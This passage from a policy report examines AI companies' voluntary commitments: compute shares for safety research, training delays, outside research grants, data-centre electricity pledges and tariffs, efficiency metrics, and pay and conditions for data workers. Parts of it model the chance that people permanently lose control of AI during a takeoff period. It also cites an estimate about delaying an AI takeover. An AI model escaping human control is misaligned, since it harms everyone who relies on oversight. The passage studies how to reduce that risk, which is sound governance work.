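Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer overcounting capabilities work to undercounting it. They note that the most robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does. But companies would then get no credit for moving compute to safety, so Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition.

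Their preference makes sense for a limit on capabilities research. It works less well for a promise to fund safety, because a developer would get no credit for research that made its models both safer and more useful. Some of the most valuable safety research may do both. A developer under pressure to reach 10% might move its researchers to less valuable projects that clearly qualify. Reporting mixed work as a separate category could reduce that temptation.

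Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to get around it, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the error might be tolerable for a limit on capabilities research, which takes 64% in their example, but it would be too large to check a promise about safety research that takes 4%.

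Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute are necessary for nearly any plan to slow AI development, since a company could otherwise do restricted work on chips that nobody monitors. Disclosures would also help establish a baseline for voluntary commitments. If a company had published audited figures for two years before making a promise, outsiders could estimate much better what it would have spent anyway.

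### Whether customers or capabilities research should give up the compute

A developer that devotes more compute to safety must take it from another use, such as serving customers or capabilities research. If it takes compute from serving customers, they get slower service or pay more, but the next model isn't delayed. If it takes compute from capabilities research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. Gan compares these options in a mathematical model of a single developer.

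The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, during which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At the start, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If it keeps those shares, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI before the period ends.

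A regulator wants to reduce this chance without taking too much from customers. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no advance in capabilities can be delayed by more than 12 months.

Customers in the model value compute at a diminishing rate. If their share falls from 45% to i, they lose

1 − √(i / 45%)

of the value of their services. Setting this loss equal to 11.5% gives i = 35.2%. Capabilities research keeps its 50%, so 14.8% is left for safety.

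Tripling safety compute makes safety knowledge accumulate only about 36% faster, because the model assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. This still cuts the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 57.7%, since the knowledge reduces every later danger.

Timing matters about as much as the amount. In the best customer-funded plan that Gan tested, more than a third of compute goes to safety at the start, and the share falls back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the final level. Customers lose the same overall, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. Early investment works better because the safety knowledge protects against more of the danger, and because customers lose less while the developer is small and its model is weaker.

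| Plan | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Extra safety from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Extra safety from capabilities research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |
| Extra safety from customers, mostly early | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% | None |

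The best source of compute for safety depends on how much of capabilities research's compute customers can use once the takeoff period ends and research no longer needs it. If they can use all of it, they benefit greatly from finishing sooner, so they should give up compute now to avoid a delay. If they can't use any of it, they lose little from a delay, and capabilities research should contribute. In the main case, capabilities research becomes the better source when customers would end up with less than 63.5% of all compute.

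Gan's answer also changes with the developer's starting point. If capabilities research takes more than 64% of compute, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, and it should contribute whatever customers can use later. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should free up compute for extra safety work by slowing its capabilities work. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

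Gan took the 75% and most of the other risk judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These percentages are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the early-safety plan reduces it to 14%, and the advice about who should pay stays the same.

The model's assumption that safety research works matters more. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that pausing for a year at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If nobody learned anything from safety research, moving compute to it from capabilities research would make catastrophe slightly more likely, because the developer would spend longer at each dangerous level. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger continues, a plan that reserves a constant 14.8% for safety leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

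In Gan's model, a regulator chooses where the compute for safety comes from, whereas a voluntary commitment usually leaves that choice to the company. A developer in a race would probably protect its capabilities research and take the compute from customers, even where, in Gan's model, it should do the opposite. A pledge could prevent this by setting both a minimum amount of compute for safety and a limit on compute for capabilities research.

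### A quarter of compute at a set level of capability

A developer might commit a larger share of its compute if the commitment took effect later. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies promise to devote 25% of their compute to safety when their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

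The author, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, took the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often makes up at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The reasoning behind the threshold starts with the Chernobyl disaster, which caused about $700 billion of damage. Arguably the worst AI attack so far, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, caused $3–6 billion. If AI becomes twice as dangerous with every five points on the index, as the author assumes for simplicity, it would reach the scale of Chernobyl at a score of about 203 to 208.

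The author admits that this is a very rough way to choose a number. A nuclear plant's construction cost has little to do with a developer's research, and there is no good evidence that danger doubles every five points. Still, a rough threshold that outsiders can measure may be better than a precise-sounding one that only the company can interpret. The promise would be easier to enforce if it also covered unreleased models, since a developer might use one internally for months before anyone outside could score it.

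The 25% proposal asks for less than some others. Its author calls it "obviously, not enough", but thinks companies might agree to it and that it could set a precedent. A more demanding option, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would reserve at least 70% of compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research that outsiders can see, leaving only 5% for everything else, including training more capable models.

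A promise with a threshold is easier to sign because it requires nothing until the model reaches a set score. It is also harder to keep, because by then the developer may be close to enormous profits. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in similar circumstances. A promise that rose gradually, for example by two percentage points of compute for every five points on the index, would show much sooner whether a company intended to keep it.

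### Delay as an investment

Developers can also spend time on safety by postponing a model while they improve their safeguards. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

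The delay may have very little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's researchers and chips can keep working on other things that speed up later models. In Gan's model, a developer gets about the same effect by moving one percentage point of its compute out of capabilities research throughout the takeoff period.

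The forecast measures only how much later the danger arrives. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security, the benefit could be much greater than two or three days' delay. Outsiders can judge that only if the company publishes what it did with the time.

The cost of the delay to Anthropic is also hard to estimate. The company spends about $4.6 billion on compute in six weeks, but the chips stay in use, so the delay probably costs much less. The main costs are the revenue the next model would have earned in its first six weeks and the loss of any customers who leave for a competitor in the meantime.

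In August, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards models for good results. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Constantin attributes these delays partly to the break-in at Hugging Face and partly to strong test results from Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

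A threshold that OpenAI had set for itself may have contributed to a costly pause, which can't be said of most voluntary commitments. Nobody can know whether the company would have stopped after the break-in alone. Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, but announced its own delay three months later.

A promise of time, like a promise of money, is hard to judge without knowing what the company would have done anyway. For example, a company can announce a six-week delay to a training run that late chips would have delayed anyway. It could make the promise more credible by giving an auditor its training schedule in advance. The company should also specify in the promise how it will use the freed compute, or it may use the same chips to speed up other capabilities research.

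Continuous limits could slow AI much more than a single delay. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. Such a cap would cost developers far more than a six-week delay, so few are likely to accept it unless their competitors do too.

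### Money for outside researchers

A developer can avoid many of these accounting problems by funding outside researchers. The recipients can confirm how much they received, and the developer can't count its own product work as a grant to them. The developer is also more likely to be spending money it wouldn't have spent otherwise, because it has less commercial reason to pay for research that its competitors can read.

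So far the sums have been tiny. The developers' joint AI Safety Fund, at just over $10 million, equals about 0.025% of Anthropic's current annual compute spending. By the rough calculation above, Anthropic's own safety research uses compute worth more than a hundred times the fund every year. In December 2023, OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI.

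Developers also support outside research in other ways, such as fellowships and free access to their models, and they don't generally publish a total. The true share is therefore higher than these two funds alone account for, but would have to be many times higher to reach 1%.

Committing 0.5% of its compute spending would cost Anthropic about $200 million a year at its current rate. This is small next to its other expenses, but each year it would be about twenty times the AI Safety Fund's original total. Grant-makers might struggle to find enough good projects at first, so the share could start lower and rise over several years. A pooled fund with independent reviewers would make it easier for researchers to criticise the companies that pay for their work.

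Developers may prefer to give compute instead of cash, and many outside researchers need compute. But a company can make its gift look much larger by valuing it at the price it charges customers. If it donates computing time that it would sell for $10 million but that costs $4 million to provide, and the chips would otherwise have been idle, its additional investment is at most $4 million.

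## Energy: paying for power and using less of it

A company can promise to pay the full cost of the electricity its data centres use, to use clean electricity, or to use less electricity for each unit of computing. It can do one of these without doing the other two.

In Indiana, a subsidiary of the utility NiSource is building a 2,600-megawatt gas-fired power plant for Amazon's data centres, according to *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers* by Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group that wants a moratorium on new data centres. If Amazon paid for the whole plant, that might protect other customers from its cost, but the plant would still emit carbon dioxide. More efficient chips would let Amazon do more computing with the same power, but they wouldn't change who paid for the plant or how much gas it burned at full power.

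### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The largest American promise about data-centre electricity covers only the first of the three, the cost. President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March 2026 with seven signatories: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay electricity bills. The text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* contains five commitments:

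1. Companies will build, bring or buy the power their data centres need, from "new or otherwise additive power plants", and pay its full cost. Where possible, they will add extra capacity for the public.
2. They will pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment that their data centres require, including upgrades to the wider network.
3. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity.
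4. They will hire locally and set up training programmes.
5. They will work with grid operators to make the grid more reliable and, whenever possible, offer their backup generators when power is scarce.

The first three could require enormous sums. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, put the new costs of meeting data-centre demand at hundreds of billions of dollars. They cite a forecast by the consultancy ICF that residential rates will rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 unless utilities charge data centres differently. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses that it receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.)

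Yet the pledge has no penalty, auditor or deadline, and it doesn't define what makes a power plant "additive". The companies also can't carry it out alone, because state utility commissions decide which costs a utility may recover and from which customers. A company could intend to pay for all of a new power line and still be billed for only part of it.

In July the White House expanded the pledge to more than 300 organisations, including state governors, utilities, electricity cooperatives and companies that build data centres. *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* says that the signatories together cover roughly 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. It presents the expansion as an answer to sceptics, including The Wall Street Journal, who had doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge. More signatures make the pledge easier to carry out, because a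 utility that has signed will find it harder to oppose a separate rate for data centres, but they don't create a penalty for breaking it.

It is also unclear how much of the spending would have happened without the pledge. Virginia approved a special rate for very large users in November 2025, four months before the pledge, and Indiana passed a law on the subject the same year. Where a rule already makes a data centre pay, a promise to pay adds little. Companies that urgently need power may also pay for new plants and lines anyway, because waiting for someone else to build them would cost more. The pledge probably adds most in states that still spread these costs across all customers.

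The companies had good reason to fear legislation, which may explain why they accepted such expensive terms. By 20 February 2026, legislators in 30 states had filed more than 300 bills on data centres, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Local opposition had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects in 2025, worth a potential $156 billion. This fits the model in which companies promise more when a law is more likely. However, the pledge may not satisfy opponents. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres, but only 15% of those opponents gave energy costs as a reason.

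Keeping the fifth commitment could increase air pollution, because most backup generators burn diesel. Amazon has asked for permission to keep 909 of them at its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts, according to the Citizens Action Coalition. A data centre can also help by using less power during a shortage. A 100-megawatt site that halved its consumption for 50 hours a year would use about 0.3% less electricity over the year, though some expensive chips would sit idle during those hours.

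### How a tariff makes the promise binding

A tariff is a utility's schedule of prices and terms, which the utility can enforce once a state commission has approved it. Virginia's tariff applies to customers that demand 25 megawatts or more. As Klaus and MacCarthy describe it, these customers must pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of their generation costs, however little electricity they use. They must also sign contracts for at least 14 years and provide millions of dollars in collateral per megawatt.

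Suppose a data centre contracts for 100 megawatts. If it used all of that, it would owe $10 million a year for transmission and distribution and $20 million for generation, excluding fuel. These two sums are invented, but the percentages are Virginia's. The table shows what the data centre would pay, in $ million a year, if it used less.

| Share of contracted power used | Payment without minimums | Transmission and distribution under the tariff | Generation under the tariff | Total under the tariff | Costs not covered |
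|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 21 | 8.5 | 14 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 12 | 8.5 | 12 | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 8.5 | 12 | 20.5 | 9.5 |

If the building stood empty for all 14 years, its owner would still pay $287 million. Other customers or the utility's shareholders would pay the remaining $133 million, unless the utility found someone else to use the equipment. The tariff therefore guarantees about two thirds of the cost. That is much better than no guarantee, but readers of the pledge might expect more from a promise to pay "the full cost". Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's utility commission, also thinks Virginia may need to adjust its rules so that data centres pay all the costs they impose on the system.

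The collateral protects customers if the owner goes bankrupt. At $2 million per megawatt, for instance, this data centre would have to provide $200 million, or almost ten years of minimum payments. The collateral works like the performance bonds described earlier, except that the owner can't get connected without it.

A high minimum costs little to a company that is confident it will use the power, but much more to a developer that has requested power in several states and expects to build in only one. It is therefore a good costly signal. The signal is useful to utilities because, according to an estimate Klaus and MacCarthy cite, as much as half of the large data-centre capacity announced for 2026 might never be built.

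Google's proposed contract with the Michigan utility DTE set the minimum at 80% of Google's full anticipated demand, but the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2026) recommended at least 90%, along with higher exit fees. In the example above, an 80% minimum on both charges would leave up to $6 million a year uncovered, and a 90% minimum would leave up to $3 million.

Companies have sometimes helped write these terms. Utility Dive reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined consumer advocates in a settlement on Indiana Michigan Power's tariff for large users. The utility expected its peak demand in Indiana to grow from 2,800 megawatts to more than 7,000 by 2030, so misallocating costs could have been very expensive for its other customers.

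### Attempts to turn the pledge into law

The North Carolina utility Duke Energy signed the expanded pledge on 23 July 2026. Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson immediately asked it to make the pledge enforceable (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*). "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," Jackson said. He and Stein wanted a tariff, approved by the state's utilities commission, that would charge data centres the full cost of serving them.

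Duke replied that it supported the principle, and announced a framework under which data centres would make long-term commitments, pay for their connections and provide financial protection against cancelled projects. A few days earlier, one of its two North Carolina utilities had agreed to a proposed rate settlement, which the commission still had to approve. The settlement would also require the utility to take part in a fast-track process to develop rates for large users. Jackson refused to join the settlement because it would raise residential rates by about 9.5% over two years. Duke described the increase as an average of 3.7% a year across all customer types.

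State officials could quote the pledge back to Duke. But Duke had agreed to the fast-track process before it signed, so the pledge didn't cause that agreement.

Patel's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (2026) reports that Congress was also moving towards legislation that week. On 16 September the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to Portuondo and Davidson's *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (2026). Its lead sponsors, Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat from Florida, were both in competitive races for re-election, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

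The bill is weaker than the vote suggests. It tells state regulators to consider rules that would make data centres cover the higher costs they cause, but Congress can't force states to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates, as Gold (2026) explains in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and Trump's signature. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the November midterm elections and expected it to "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making.

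Other proposals would give companies something in return. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff of California would make terms like those in the pledge a condition of priority connection to the grid. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wants to reserve his state's sales-tax exemption for data centres that meet the state's new standards, which include paying for the generation built to serve them. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the exemption will cost the state more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so losing a share of it would hurt a company more than losing its status as a signatory.

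### Google in Indiana

A tariff can make a company pay for the costs it causes only if somebody can identify those costs. This has been hard to do for Google's planned data centre in Monrovia, Indiana.

In April 2026, the local utility, AES Indiana, asked the state's utility commission to approve its contract with Google, which it said aligned with the White House pledge. AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs* says Google will pay for all its energy and all the new infrastructure it requires. The contract lasts at least 15 years and includes financial guarantees, a minimum level of demand and exit provisions. The commission approved the plan on 7 October.

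According to Cassel's *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (2026), both companies and the regulators say that Google will pay all the costs of the $737 million project. A consumer group still fears that other customers could end up paying for $74 million of transmission upgrades. Citizens Action Coalition's *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* (2026) summarises testimony in which the coalition had asked the commission to make Google pay for every network upgrade, even if the data centre closed early.

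*Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports an expert's view that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to a particular data centre, but that regional upgrades raise harder questions about who benefits and how different areas should share the cost. For example, a substation beside a data centre may serve nobody else, while a stronger power line 50 miles away may also prevent blackouts in several towns.

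Suppose a utility replaces such a line for $100 million because of a new data centre, but would have had to replace it eight years later anyway. One could attribute to the data centre either the whole $100 million or only the cost of spending it eight years early, which is about $42 million at an interest rate of 7%. Both methods are defensible, and a company could claim to be paying "100%" under either. In a press release about Missouri, Google says that it covers infrastructure costs "directly driven by its operations", which allows for the narrower method.

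AES Indiana's main defence is that other customers will save money, because a big new customer can take on part of the grid's large fixed costs. The utility projects that existing customers will save about $770 million over the life of the contract, or roughly $96 a year for each of its 533,000 customers. The projection depends on Google using as much power as forecast. According to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*, the contribution would be about $300 million at the contract's minimum demand. That is about $38 a year per customer.

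On these figures, customers would gain even if they paid the disputed $74 million. Lower bills therefore wouldn't show that Google had paid every cost it caused, which is what the pledge promises. The projections also come from the utility, which earns more when it builds more. AES Indiana says the upgrades Google pays for will strengthen the grid for everyone. This may well be true, but it is also the usual argument for charging everyone a share of the cost.

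Outsiders can't easily check the numbers. The Citizens Action Coalition complained that AES Indiana had marked the contract's length and rates as confidential, though the utility has since published the minimum length. The commission can examine confidential terms, so this promise is easier to verify than most AI commitments, but households have to trust the commission's judgement.

The commission has already agreed to reconsider a related decision, its June approval of a $71 million rate increase for AES Indiana. The state's official consumer advocate and the coalition both petitioned for a rehearing (Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, 2026). According to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026), the coalition said AES had played down the chance of a large data centre while it was already signing agreements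 with Google. The coalition argues that such a large customer changes how the utility should divide its costs among all its customers, though it doesn't claim that the increase contains specific Google costs.

The data centre may also grow. Its first phase needs 390 megawatts, but the coalition says other filings suggest the centre will eventually need 1,200, as Indiana Public Media's *Activist group blasts energy project related to Monrovia data center* (2026) reports. At that size, AES would need more power plants than the approved plan includes.

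The coalition lists larger sums elsewhere in Indiana. By its count, Duke is passing on $216 million of network upgrades for a Meta data centre to all its customers in the state, and Indiana Michigan Power is doing the same with more than $400 million for Google and Amazon sites. All three technology companies have signed the pledge. The coalition campaigns against data centres, and regulators might say that some of these upgrades benefit everyone. Still, the cases suggest that a signatory's promise to pay doesn't determine what its utility charges other customers.

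*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) explains why a utility might not object. Utilities compete to attract technology companies, and can pay for discounts to them by charging other customers more.

### Higher prices across a region

Data centres can raise other people's bills even when they pay for every wire and power plant that a regulator assigns to them. In many regions, utilities buy capacity (a guarantee that power plants will be available when needed) at a common price. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day. New data centres add 5,000 megawatts, and the price rises to $150. The data centres pay about $274 million a year for their own share. Existing customers pay about $1.8 billion a year more, and no invoice links that increase to a particular data centre.

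This has happened on a large scale in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Its independent market monitor tied roughly $23 billion in higher costs to expected demand from data centres, according to Fortune (2026).

The pledge's first commitment could prevent such increases if companies added enough new supply as they added demand. But the pledge sets no timetable, and a plant that opens three years after the data centre doesn't hold down prices in the meantime. Buying power from an existing plant doesn't help either, because somebody else must replace that power. A stricter version would require each company to have new capacity running before its data centre reached full power, and to pay into a fund for other customers if it didn't.

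Using existing lines better may also reduce the costs. In November, Google (2026) and Ohio Power Company proposed a voluntary scheme to Ohio's regulator that would use advanced transmission technology to add capacity.

### Clean electricity and climate targets

The pledge does not require the new power to be clean. Several signatories have separately promised clean power, but their total emissions have been rising. The table uses the companies' own reports on 2024 (for Microsoft, the financial year ending in June 2024).

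| Company | Target | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions between 2019 and 2030 | Up 51% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Up 23% since 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up about 33% since 2019 |

Google would have to cut its emissions by two thirds in six years to reach its target from there. The totals include emissions from making chips, constructing buildings and, in Amazon's case, running a huge delivery business, so they don't measure the effect of AI alone. They also don't prove that the targets have had no effect. Microsoft's emissions rose by 23% while its energy use rose by 168%, and its emissions would presumably have risen more without its purchases of clean power.

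Companies can also claim to run on clean electricity when much of their power comes from fossil fuels, because they usually compare the electricity they use with the clean electricity they buy over a whole year. Google has bought enough clean electricity to match its annual use since 2017, but when matched hour by hour, only about two thirds of the electricity it used in 2024 was carbon-free.

A recent deal shows why the two measures differ. In July 2026, Google agreed to support an Arkansas solar project with 2.5 gigawatts of generation and 2.9 gigawatt-hours of battery storage, due for completion in 2029 (Johnson, 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*). If the panels averaged a quarter of their maximum output, they would produce as much electricity in a year as a data centre drawing a constant 625 megawatts uses. But full batteries could run that data centre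 for less than five hours, and a winter night lasts about 14. For the rest of the night, it would depend on other power plants, many of which burn gas.

Google has promised that by 2030 it will match its electricity use with carbon-free power every hour, everywhere it operates. This costs much more than annual matching because it requires storage or plants that can run at night, such as nuclear or geothermal plants. Hourly matching is also easier to connect to actual emissions.

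One way to pay for such plants is a special tariff, which Google (2026) described in slides for Oregon officials. The customer and the utility choose a source of clean capacity together. The customer pays for it and receives credit for the ordinary energy and capacity it replaces. If clean power cost $90 a megawatt-hour and the credit were $60, a data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would pay about $26 million extra a year. This extra payment is unusually close to a direct measure of additional investment, provided that the credit is accurate and the plant wouldn't have been built anyway.

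The Indiana contract again shows that the promises are separate. Even if Google pays every cost there, much of the power will probably come from fossil fuels because, according to the Citizens Action Coalition, the plan doesn't include enough renewable energy to offset the data centre's use.

### Using less electricity per computation

The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

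PUE = total energy the facility uses ÷ energy the computing equipment uses.

A data centre that uses 120 gigawatt-hours a year, 100 of them for its computers, has a PUE of 1.2. The other 20 mostly go to cooling and to losses in electrical equipment. The best possible PUE is 1.

PUE is easy to measure, but it doesn't account for how much work the computers do with their electricity. Suppose this operator installs new chips that do the same work with 50 gigawatt-hours instead of 100. Some of the cooling and lighting runs however much electricity the computers use, so the overhead falls only from 20 gigawatt-hours to 15. The data centre now uses 65 gigawatt-hours, 46% less than before, but its PUE has worsened from 1.2 to 1.3. An operator could also leave thousands of idle servers switched on without worsening its PUE, because their electricity counts as computing.

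PUE also leaves out carbon and water. Evaporative cooling generally uses less electricity than a closed loop but much more water, so a company can improve its PUE by drawing more water from the local supply.

Europe's main voluntary promise, the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, relies heavily on PUE. Cloud companies and data-centre operators launched it in 2021 to make European data centres climate neutral by 2030. New data centres were to reach a PUE of 1.3 in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones, at full capacity, by 2025. Existing ones have until 2030. Operators also promised to match 75% of their electricity with renewable or hourly carbon-free energy by the end of 2025 and 100% by the end of 2030.

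Unlike most AI commitments, the pact sets numerical targets with deadlines. Whether they require investment depends on the operator. Google's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2024, so they already meet a target of 1.3. The industry average in the Uptime Institute's survey that year was 1.56. An average operator whose computers used 100 gigawatt-hours a year would have to save 26 gigawatt-hours a year to reach 1.3, which might mean replacing its cooling system. At €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, it would save €2.6 million a year, so some of the investment would pay for itself. Setting the target as a percentage improvement would not be fairer, because the best operators have almost no overhead left to cut.

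Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 later required new data centres to reach a PUE of 1.2 from July 2026 and existing ones to reach 1.3 by 2030. A German operator that kept its voluntary promise under the pact to reach 1.3 would therefore be doing no more than the law required.

EU rules from 2024 require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report annually on their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable energy. The European Commission described this reporting as the first phase of a common rating scheme, which would make it easier for customers to compare data centres. Officials can use the individual reports to see whether an operator is improving, but the EU's public database contains only aggregated figures, so a campaigner checking one company's promise still depends largely on what that company publishes.

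AI companies can probably save more electricity by improving chips and software than by reducing data-centre overhead. At a PUE of 1.09, eliminating all the overhead would save about 8% of a data centre's electricity, while a new generation of chips or a smaller model that does the same job can save far more. A promise to cut electricity per computation faster than the expected trend would capture these savings. To keep it, a company might have to retire old chips early or leave fewer machines idle.

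Even a substantial promise to improve efficiency doesn't limit total electricity use. A company that halves its electricity per computation but does five times as much computing uses two and a half times as much electricity. It will need new power plants and lines to supply the increase, and its neighbours will want to know who is paying for them.

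## Labour standards for data workers

Paying data workers a living wage would probably cost a frontier developer far less than a serious commitment on compute or electricity. But developers rarely employ these workers directly, and the contractors that do often can't raise wages unless the developer pays more for the work.

### How developers buy data work

A developer usually agrees a price and a deadline with a contractor, which then finds the workers. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such contractors. Some, like Sama, are outsourcing companies that employ people in offices. Others, like Clickworker, run online platforms where people sign up as independent contractors and earn a small sum per task. Appen does both. The chain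 can also be longer. Microsoft, for example, hosts a platform that connects to Appen and Clickworker, which have their own workers.

Each link in a chain of contractors makes it easier for a company to avoid responsibility for low pay. In January 2023, Time reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the price also had to cover its other costs. A developer can say it pays a decent price, and the contractor can say the price leaves little for wages. Workers rarely see the contract, so they can't check either claim.

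A client that pays only for finished work also gives its contractor a reason not to pay workers for training, waiting or corrections. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that workers in five countries said Outlier, a platform run by the American data company Scale AI, mostly didn't pay them for training and meetings. Counting all the unpaid time, one worker in Portugal estimated that they earned around $4 an hour, and one in the United States less than $5.

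When data includes disturbing material, the developer often knows best what it contains, but the contractor is supposed to protect the workers. The harm may also appear after the work ends. Appen's counselling for content moderators in the Philippines continues for two weeks after they leave, whereas the union federation UNI Global recommends at least 24 months of support. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, found that suitable psychological support was extremely limited and that non-disclosure agreements routinely stopped workers from reporting harm.

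A long-running case could settle who is responsible for the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. Former moderators, employed by Sama to review Facebook posts, accuse Meta and its contractors of forced labour, unlawful dismissal and damage to their mental health. In June 2023 a judge called Facebook their "true employer" in an interim ruling, according to Foxglove (2023), a British legal campaign group that supports the moderators. Meta then lost an appeal arguing that it could not be sued in Kenya, Newsday reported.

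In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta official to answer questions about her statement that the company had no part in hiring or dismissing the moderators (Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026)). The ruling was procedural, and the moderators were still waiting for a full hearing four years after the first petition in 2022.

### Recent evidence on pay and conditions

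A small survey suggests that many Kenyan data workers earn the legal minimum but not enough to live on. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes 57 responses collected with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of about $170 from their main platform or employer, and men about $200. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women reached WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", which covers living expenses and work costs such as internet access. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

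The workers volunteered for the survey during a wave of layoffs, so the results may be worse than they would be for Kenyan data workers as a whole.

The best evidence on individual companies comes from Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford and in Berlin. Fairwork (2025) studied Appen's site in Imus, in the Philippines, where about 1,400 data workers earned a fixed $278 a month. This was above the local minimum wage, but 21% of the 129 workers who answered a survey said they always worried about covering their living costs, and another 36% worried most of the time.

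Some Appen projects measured "tool time", which stopped counting after two minutes without activity. One woman said she asked colleagues to move her mouse so she could go to the toilet. When a client had no work, Appen put people on "mandatory time off" without pay. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but the same woman said she had sometimes waited months. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked for Appen for three years or more, and none had a permanent contract.

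Contractors dispute some of the wider criticism. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task whenever they choose and pays at least the minimum wage in each country. Whether it pays the minimum wage depends partly on which hours it counts.

Some data work is very well paid. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Developers have to compete for lawyers because they can earn good money elsewhere, whereas someone who labels photographs in Nairobi usually has fewer job options.

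### Guidelines for the companies that buy the work

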